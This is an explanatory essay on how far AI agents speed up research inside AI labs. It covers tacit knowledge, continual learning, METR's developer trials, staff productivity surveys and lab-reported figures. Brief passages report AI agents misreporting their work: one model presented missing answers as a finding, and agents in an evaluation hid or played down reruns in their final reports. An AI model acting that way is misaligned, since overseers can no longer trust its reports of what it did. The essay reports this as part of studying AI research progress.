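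Suppose an agent proposes a change to the training program that would save $500,000 but would ruin a $100 million run if it had a hidden fault. By the formula above, the lab should accept the change only if it is more than 99.5% sure the change is sound, a stricter standard than the insurer's 98%. The loss is smaller if staff notice the fault early, because the lab can go back to a saved version of the model. But a fault in the training data, such as a batch of wrong answers, may not show until the run is over.

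A subtle bug can do even more damage than a failed run if it affects how the lab measures its results. For example, an agent might write a scoring program that wrongly marks down long answers. Researchers might then use it for six months and discard every method that makes the model explain itself more fully. None of their experiments would appear to fail, so they would have no reason to repeat them. When someone found the bug, the lab would have to work out which of its decisions depended on it.

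Human researchers have made expensive mistakes of this kind. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws which implied that a lab with more compute should spend most of it on making models larger. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that labs should increase training data as quickly as model size, which meant that labs had spent two years training models that were too big for their data. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla beat its earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about the same compute.

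A lab can discard a failed experiment with little loss only when it knows the experiment failed. It may not know if an agent misreads or misreports its results, as GPT-6 Astra did when it presented missing answers as a finding. If agents run many more experiments than people can check, false results may also spread into later work faster than staff can remove them.

Businesses have plenty of work they can discard if it goes wrong. An agent at the insurer could propose new rules for spotting fraud and test them on last year's claims, and a bad rule would waste only some computing time. The insurer could also let an agent prepare payments but hold the large ones for a day, so that a handler can cancel any mistaken ones before the money leaves. Using the agent would then take some of the handler's time, just as it takes a researcher's time when a lab checks an agent's code before a full training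 run.

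## Can AI labs supply the unwritten knowledge that AI agents lack?

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was recognising faces. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but can't explain how in enough detail for a stranger to do the same.

Tacit context includes this sort of knowledge, but also knowledge that is easier to pass on. The claims handler knows that one surveyor always guesses low but has never had a reason to write it down, and the insurer can fix that with a sentence. A researcher's explanation for dropping an experiment may be in a private message that an agent can't open, and the lab can fix that by changing who may read what. The same researcher may also look at the error scores from a training run and sense that something is wrong without being able to say what.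 That hunch is harder to pass on because it comes from having watched hundreds of training runs.

New employees pick up all of this as they work, but today's agents mostly don't. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses, and ordinary use doesn't change them. During a session, an agent can also use the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount at once, such as instructions, files and earlier steps. That text disappears when the session ends unless someone saves it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep old memories but can't form new ones. If an agent learns on Monday that the lab distrusts one of its tests, it will know this on Tuesday only if it can read a note about it.

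### Patel's case for learning on the job

Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from experience, as an employee does. Patel (2025) blames AI's weak returns in large companies mainly on the lack of it. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to help with his podcast by tidying transcripts, choosing clips and co-writing essays. These short, text-only tasks should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. If he rewrote a model's first few paragraphs, its later suggestions improved, but by the next session it had lost everything it had learned about his taste.

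He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. Nobody will play well on the first try, however good the notes become.

Summaries lose information too. When a session gets long, the coding agent Claude Code condenses it into a summary and continues from that. Patel found that it then often undid an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change. An agent in a lab could likewise remove an odd-looking line of training code that somebody added to prevent a rare bug.

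In June 2025, Patel gave even odds to AI doing a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and to AI learning a white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. Six months later, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, applied the argument to AI research. He finds it implausible that labs could build an automated researcher first and have it work out continual learning, as some people expect. He argues that such a system would have to solve a problem that has defeated people for decades, without even a child's ability to learn. He expected labs to release early versions of continual learning within a year, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

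Patel also thinks the labs' spending suggests they are not close to having a model that can learn on the job. They pay for training exercises that teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, which would be a waste if such a model were coming soon. This is weak evidence, because a lab that expects to automate research in three years still needs customers until then, and customers want help with spreadsheets.

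He also judges models by their revenue. He argued that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on models that could really do knowledge work. Todd's figure of $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 shows that models can be worth a lot without human-like learning. But that is still less than 1% of the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year.

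In August 2026, Patel repeated his view in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that an AI can't do a whole job as well as a person if all it can do is leave notes for its next session.

### Can notes and records replace learning?

The AI newsletter Interconnects replied to Patel in 2025 that his problem was an engineering problem, and that almost nobody had collected the relevant records of their job in a form a model could read. Its author had never tried giving a model the newsletter's entire archive, although at an estimated 500,000 tokens (pieces of words) it would have fitted into some models' context windows. He expected that with better memory features and search tools, AI systems would soon seem to learn continually even though their weights stayed the same. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes a similar combination of long context, good summaries and detailed documentation.

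A whole lab's records won't fit in a model's context window. Suppose 1,000 employees each write 2,000 words a day in code, messages and notes. That is 2 million words, or about 2.7 million tokens. The longest context windows that Interconnects described in 2025 held a little over a million tokens, less than half of what this lab writes in a day. An agent would have to search the records and read only what seemed relevant. This works well when the agent knows what to look for, but one that doesn't know a colleague tried sparse attention last spring may never search for why the attempt failed.

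The lab could instead train the model on its records, which would put the knowledge into the weights. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new material. Stephanie Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* (2026) tests whether a model that uses its context to recognise its current task can make more targeted weight updates and so forget less.

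In a reply to Patel's essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could work similarly. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he sees these as differences of degree and thinks models are improving at both. He expects labs to fully automate AI research before AI can learn from experience as efficiently as the best people do, because labs can make up for slow learning with more practice and compute. He also doubts that poor learning is usually what holds agents back. In 2025, agents did worse than software engineers who had only three hours for a task, which leaves little time to learn on the job.

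An author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, replied that excellent coding agents would come first and speed up research so much that continual learning would follow within the same year. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic.

Much of the dispute depends on whether AI research requires learning on the job. If it does, a lab can't count on automated researchers to invent continual learning. If notes, search and occasional retraining are good enough, the lab can automate research first and have the agents work on continual learning.

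### What a lab has on record

An AI lab is unusually well placed to try substitutes for unwritten knowledge. Its code and most of its discussions are already text, and every training run leaves a log of the settings, the data and the error score at each step. An insurer, by contrast, learns a good deal from phone calls and visits to damaged homes, and has to write up what it learns before an agent can use it. A lab can also turn old experiments into practice questions by hiding the results and asking a model to predict them.

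Still, a workplace can do everything on computers and leave a lot unwritten. Anyone can read the code of a large open-source program and every past change to it. But when *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied developers of such programs, many said the AI tools lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. One said that AI behaved like a new contributor and made changes in the wrong place. Another knew that a strange line of code had to stay because some users still relied on an older version, and found this sort of thing very hard to explain to a model.

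Failed experiments are a bigger gap. Suppose researchers tried 20 versions of sparse attention and wrote up the two that worked. A model trained only on the write-ups would predict that sparse attention nearly always works. The logs would include the other 18 runs and their bad scores, but probably not whether each run failed because of a poor idea or a bug in the code. An agent using the logs might then reject a good idea because of a bug in an earlier test.

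Experienced staff also know which results to distrust. They may remember that one test leaked into the training data, or that a colleague always reports higher scores than anyone else can reproduce. People tend to share this kind of knowledge in casual conversation.

Labs' records of research should improve as agents do more of the work, because an agent's session leaves a transcript of everything it tried, and few human researchers document their failures so completely. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, such transcripts revealed reruns that the agents had hidden or played down in their final reports. A lab that keeps and checks its transcripts could have much better training material in a few years.

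### Can models choose the next experiment?

Research taste is the hardest part of tacit context to write down, but a lab can test for it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test based on real sessions in which the company's researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

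Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly, so a model with the same ability as the researcher would win most of the comparisons. The results therefore don't show that the models have better taste than the researchers.

Anthropic also tried 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If we assume that this figure applies to Mythos Preview, we can estimate how often it would win overall. Let f be the share of moments at which researchers choose badly:

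overall win rate = 0.64 × f + 0.20 × (1 − f)

If researchers chose badly half the time, Mythos Preview would win 42% of comparisons. It would win 50% only if they chose badly about 68% of the time, which seems unlikely for experienced staff. So the model probably had worse judgement than the researchers overall, but it could have been useful as a second opinion when they were stuck. Newer models may do better.

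Nobody ran the experiments that the models suggested, so the judge could see where the researcher's choice had led but had to guess where the model's would have led. The judge was also a Claude model assessing other Claude models, although the 20% result shows that it didn't simply favour them. The test covers small decisions within an investigation, and a model might be good at those but poor at deciding which project deserves a month of the lab's compute.

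Another test of taste is to predict which of two ideas will work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues took 1,585 pairs of competing ideas from research papers and tested whether language models could pick the one that had scored higher on benchmarks. The leading models of the time did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, but a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 other pairs and given a tool for searching papers got 77% right. The researchers also tested human experts on ideas in language processing, where the experts got 48.9% right and the trained system got 64.4%.

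This suggests that a model can learn some research taste from records of past experiments, and that human taste is easier to match than people assume. Labs have many more of these records than are public. But somebody has already screened published ideas, and much of a good researcher's skill may lie in discarding the hopeless ones before anybody tests them. Choosing between two ideas is also easier than coming up with a new one.

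Anthropic argues that labs can make fast progress even if AI never develops good taste, because major new ideas arrive years apart and most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In one study, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

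Taste matters more when an agent can't rely on trial and error, either because each attempt costs millions of dollars or because nobody has yet decided what to measure. Anthropic says its staff are still better than Claude at choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

### Expert users and METR's 2025 trial

A lab's staff can also supply what the agent doesn't know. A researcher who knows the project can explain an odd line of code, notice an implausible result and take over when the agent gets stuck. If this were enough, AI should help experts a great deal on projects they know well.

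Becker and colleagues tested something close to this at METR between February and June 2025. They recruited 16 developers of open-source programs that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on these programs for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task.

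When it was, the developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes after a colleague's review. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The trial measured

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

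after adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks. The result was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it. The developers had expected it to take 76 minutes, and even afterwards they believed it had taken 80. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

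The AI slowed the developers down even though they were free to ignore it. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were overconfident in the AI, and those who thought it was saving them time had no reason to stop using it. They also knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of tasks they had done before. The tools performed poorly on such large programs and lacked the unwritten knowledge described above. They were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

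The evidence on these causes is only suggestive, because splitting the 246 tasks into groups leaves few in each. Becker and colleagues also warned against applying the result to new projects or programmers working on unfamiliar code. The tools they tested are now well over a year out of date.

The developers were experts on their projects but not on AI. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Those who had slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Lab staff have far more practice than that, and the trial didn't measure how much it helps. Someone who thinks AI labs are an exception can therefore argue that the trial lacked the most important kind of expertise.

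### The follow-up that developers didn't want to join

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
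| Late 2025, 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect. METR also thinks these results probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

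An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves four hours out of 20, or 20%. If the developer keeps three of the four faster tasks out of the trial, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 13 with it, so the trial would measure a saving of only 7%.

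Some developers also worked on other things while an agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long tasks took. And some gave up on tasks once they learned they couldn't use AI for them. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. This fits METR's suspicion that the missing tasks would have raised the average speedup, although the reanalysis can't include tasks that nobody submitted.

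METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same tasks.

In mid-2025, the first trial was about the strongest evidence a pessimist could have cited. The work was entirely digital, with skilled people, good records and no nervous managers, and AI still made it slower. The advantages people claim for AI labs clearly didn't guarantee a gain with early-2025 tools. But the slowdown seems to have faded within about a year, without anyone solving continual learning, so it was a poor guide to what the same developers could do with the next generation of models.

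### How much faster do people think they are?

The developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. Such errors make progress inside the labs harder to measure, because much of the evidence comes from asking staff.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked separately about speed and value to try to get better answers. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. But the median estimate of how much more valuable AI made their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

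The two can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on core work that AI doesn't speed up, and 10 hours using AI to build charts and dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 130 hours without AI, so the researcher seems to be more than three times as fast. But if the charts and dashboards are worth only 15 hours of core work, the week's output is worth 45 hours instead of the usual 40, a gain of 12.5%.

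METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR suspects they adjusted their answers because they know about the 2025 trial, though they may also have overcorrected or do different work. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may not be typical.

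Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This wording should exclude some of the projects, such as dashboards, that they would not have taken on without AI. Anthropic finds the estimate plausible but expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, and cites METR's research to explain why.

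In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey on the use of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had cited the survey in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR considered the survey little evidence either way. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer choices and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Drawing on its own survey, METR recommends that labs ask about value instead of speed, and prioritise the answers of managers or productivity researchers over those of individual staff.

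Some methods avoid asking people for an estimate, but they have other problems. METR (2026) used the transcripts of seven technical staff to estimate how long their Claude Code tasks would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but the true productivity gain is probably much lower, because people use the agent mostly where it helps.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa (2026) used a standard economic formula for output that depends on two kinds of work:

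gain = M^β

M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the gain is √8, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code and that AI speeds up nothing else. Kwa uses uncertain data from METR's first trial to estimate that AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same result. If so, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the gain falls to about 2.1. His overall guess is 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

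*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the software analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual developers' output had grown, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster.

AI therefore probably makes lab researchers more productive now, but by less than the fourfold gain they report. Even a correct figure for individual researchers would not show how much faster the lab was improving its models, because that also depends on compute.

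### Which advantages could other companies copy?

Other companies can copy much of what labs do to give agents unwritten knowledge. An insurer can ask its claims handlers to write down why they overrule a surveyor, and let its agents search old files. It can also train its staff. Claims handlers already know the claims, so they mainly need to learn what agents are good and bad at. The economist Daron Acemoglu, quoted in Fortune's coverage of METR's first trial, argues that productivity gains from any technology require reorganisation, further investment and better skills.

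Training a model on a company's own work makes sense only if the company does that work often enough. Patel describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that people are valuable because nobody has to build a new training program for each small part of their job.

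If such a program costs $200,000 and saves $5 per use, it pays for itself after 40,000 uses. A biology laboratory with 3,000 slides a year would need more than 13 years to reach that number, while an insurer with 100,000 claims a year would need less than five months. An AI lab may be willing to pay for training on much rarer tasks, because one good research decision can be worth millions of dollars.

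Large companies have a further advantage over small ones. If continual learning works by changing a model's weights, each company will need its own version of the model. Patel points out that a copy of a model runs efficiently only when it handles thousands of requests at once. A big insurer might have enough employees and agents for that, but a local broker wouldn't. Patel also expects companies to worry about depending on one supplier, since switching would be like dismissing an employee who has spent months learning the business.

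A lab's control over the model itself is harder to copy. Anthropic was using Mythos internally in February 2026, according to Patel, but released it to the public only in June, so its researchers had a four-month head start in learning to work with it. If an agent keeps making the same mistake in a lab's experiments, the lab can try to train the next model not to make it. An insurer can write another note for the agent, or report the problem to the lab, which may not fix it unless enough other customers have it too.

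## Has AI sped up research inside the labs?

The AI labs are a good place to test whether the weaknesses that make AI disappointing at an insurer limit it equally in research, because few employers use AI so heavily. If so, the labs should have gained little from it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published figures on how AI affects their research, and METR has examined Anthropic from the inside.

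### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster the company is now improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Brinsa adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

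Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score that combines many benchmarks. METR compared how quickly the index rose before and after October 2025:

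speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

For example, if the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the speed-up is 1.9. The estimate depends a lot on how METR does the analysis.

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

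The 95% interval reflects only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions such as how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the second row is a better guide to the real uncertainty. METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4. Past scores may have understated the ability of Anthropic's models, or those models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

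A slow period before October 2025 would also inflate the result. Suppose a lab normally gains 10 points a year but gained only 8 a year in that period. If it then gains 15 a year, it will seem to have sped up by a factor of 1.9, although it is only 1.5 times as fast as usual.

Evidence from unreleased models points the other way. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old pace. The newer internal models make that harder to believe because they raised the estimate to about 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

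### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

A lab can also speed up by buying more processors or hiring more people. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute but had more trouble ruling out other explanations. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR thinks that other factors played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

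The 80% applies to the extra progress, so if Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, AI alone would have brought it to about 1.8 times that pace. If the true speed-up is 1.3 times, AI alone would have brought it to only 1.24 times.

Outsiders can't check the 80%, because the reasons for it are among the passages Anthropic removed. METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its conclusions but warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

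Toner and colleagues describe the public evidence on this subject as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says there is extremely limited evidence of how much Mythos had sped up research. METR's assessment is a big improvement on staff polls, but readers still have to take its most important judgement on trust.

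One reason to doubt that Anthropic exaggerated is that on one occasion an outside evaluator, METR, thought the gain was larger than the company had suggested. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR read the private version of the report and calculated from its figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a doubling caused by AI is a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

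### Why "well-specified tasks" matters

A task is well specified when somebody has already chosen the question and decided what counts as a good answer. Benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks, so the index does too. METR's finding concerns the kinds of tasks on which Anthropic's models improved. The models could be improving twice as fast at fixing bugs and solving mathematics problems, but no faster than before at choosing a research project.

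This is a real possibility, because labs can apply reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is vague or slow to confirm. If half of what makes a model useful improved twice as fast as before and the other half improved at the old rate, overall usefulness would improve only 1.5 times as fast.

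AI may also help most with the work that raises these scores, because agents can use benchmark results to guide a trial-and-error search. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) considers it unclear how well METR's findings apply to more complex real-world work.

The limit does less to weaken the comparison with ordinary companies, because models that score higher on well-specified tasks are a large part of what a lab produces, and customers pay for them. A factory that doubled its output of one product would still have gained something, even if its output of other products stayed the same.

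### Anthropic's figures on its own work

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent in February 2025. Staff accepted this code, and engineers still direct and review much of the work that produces it.

Anthropic also measures how often its coding agent finishes what staff ask of it. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if another Claude model judges that the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. In one such session, the agent investigated why a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. It tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic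 estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

The gains look largest when the goal is fixed. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

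Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives a broader measure by grading research tasks on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it does most of the task from a high-level request and people only supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

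To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grade. But written records may leave out the conversations in which researchers decide what to do, and the grading model may overrate work done by AI models. Because the scale has only a few levels, steady progress could also look like a sudden jump if many tasks were just short of level 4 in February.

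Still, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months would be strange if AI helped Anthropic's researchers as little as it seems to help most companies.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, says the company has met its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

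By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as agents doing three days' work for every one that researchers do. But OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything.

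Other figures come closer to measuring results. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's compute had also grown a lot. Agents succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them, but they still needed help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

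Debugging is one of the more convincing examples, because the evidence is a small change in what researchers do rather than their answers to a survey. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also declined, apparently without the questions moving to another channel staffed by people. Researchers may still take the hard problems that agents can't fix to a colleague.

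Agents do very little of the high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. The company thinks agents are speeding up research meaningfully, but it gives no figure for the overall gain and expects it to be smaller than the growth in code and experiments. OpenAI's November follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, examines where the agents' performance remains uneven.

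### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that some parts of the research are becoming automated, with people still involved.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and more investment by the organisation.

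But in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible. AI could contribute a lot to each new model while the overall pace stays the same, if progress would otherwise have slowed as the easier discoveries ran out. The interview may also refer to newer models than the report does. Still, the October finding should count for more, because a measured trend is stronger evidence than an executive's remark.

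Google DeepMind sees no speed-up while Anthropic sees a doubling, perhaps because Anthropic makes better use of AI. It may have better coding agents or have given them more freedom. The 88% and Anthropic's 26% are some evidence for this, but one counts code changes and the other counts research work of all kinds, so they don't show how far apart the labs are.

The measurements could also account for much of the difference. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, which may have included a slow period. When METR added other developers' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4. A modest speed-up is also hard to detect. METR's interval runs from about 21% below its main estimate to 47% above it. If Google DeepMind's data were equally noisy and showed a speed-up of 1.2, the interval would run from about 0.95 to 1.8. The lab couldn't rule out that there was no speed-up, even if AI had made its research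 20% faster.

The results are also harder to compare because Google DeepMind attributes its above-trend result to compute and investment, whereas METR ruled out compute as the cause at Anthropic. The labs publish these figures partly to show whether they have reached thresholds in their own safety policies, so each has an interest in the result. Only Anthropic's figures have had an eleven-week check by outsiders.

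### Most of the code is not most of the work

AI writes most of Google DeepMind's code, with no obvious effect on the pace of its research. Simple arithmetic makes this less surprising.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of them go ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, but the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 hours. It goes about 3.6 times faster, and not ten. The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is

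speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share goes.

| Share of the work sped up | Speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Speed-up if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

The 80% in this example is a share of working time, whereas Anthropic's 80% is a share of the code. If researchers used to spend 40 of every 100 hours writing code, and AI now writes 80% of that code ten times faster, AI speeds up only 32 of the 100 hours. Work that took 100 hours then takes about 71, a speed-up of 1.4 times. If checking the AI's code adds five hours, the speed-up falls to 1.3 times.

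Some of the code AI writes may also have little value. The AI safety group Redwood Research guessed in a post that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

The formula is also limited because it compares the time needed for the same project, while faster programming changes which projects people take on. One Anthropic researcher told METR that some experiments had not seemed worth a day or two of programming, but that staff now test many more ideas with AI's help. If one of those extra experiments leads to a better training method, the hours saved won't reflect its value.

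### How fast would the researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, turns the calculation around. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Taking the doubling at Anthropic as given, she estimates how much faster AI must have made its researchers:

1. Models improve because labs use more training compute and because they find better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Suppose each used to contribute half. To double the total, methods must go from one half to one and a half, which is three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
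2. Researchers need compute to test their methods. If labour and compute matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. To find better methods two to three times as fast with the same compute, a lab needs four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much in all.

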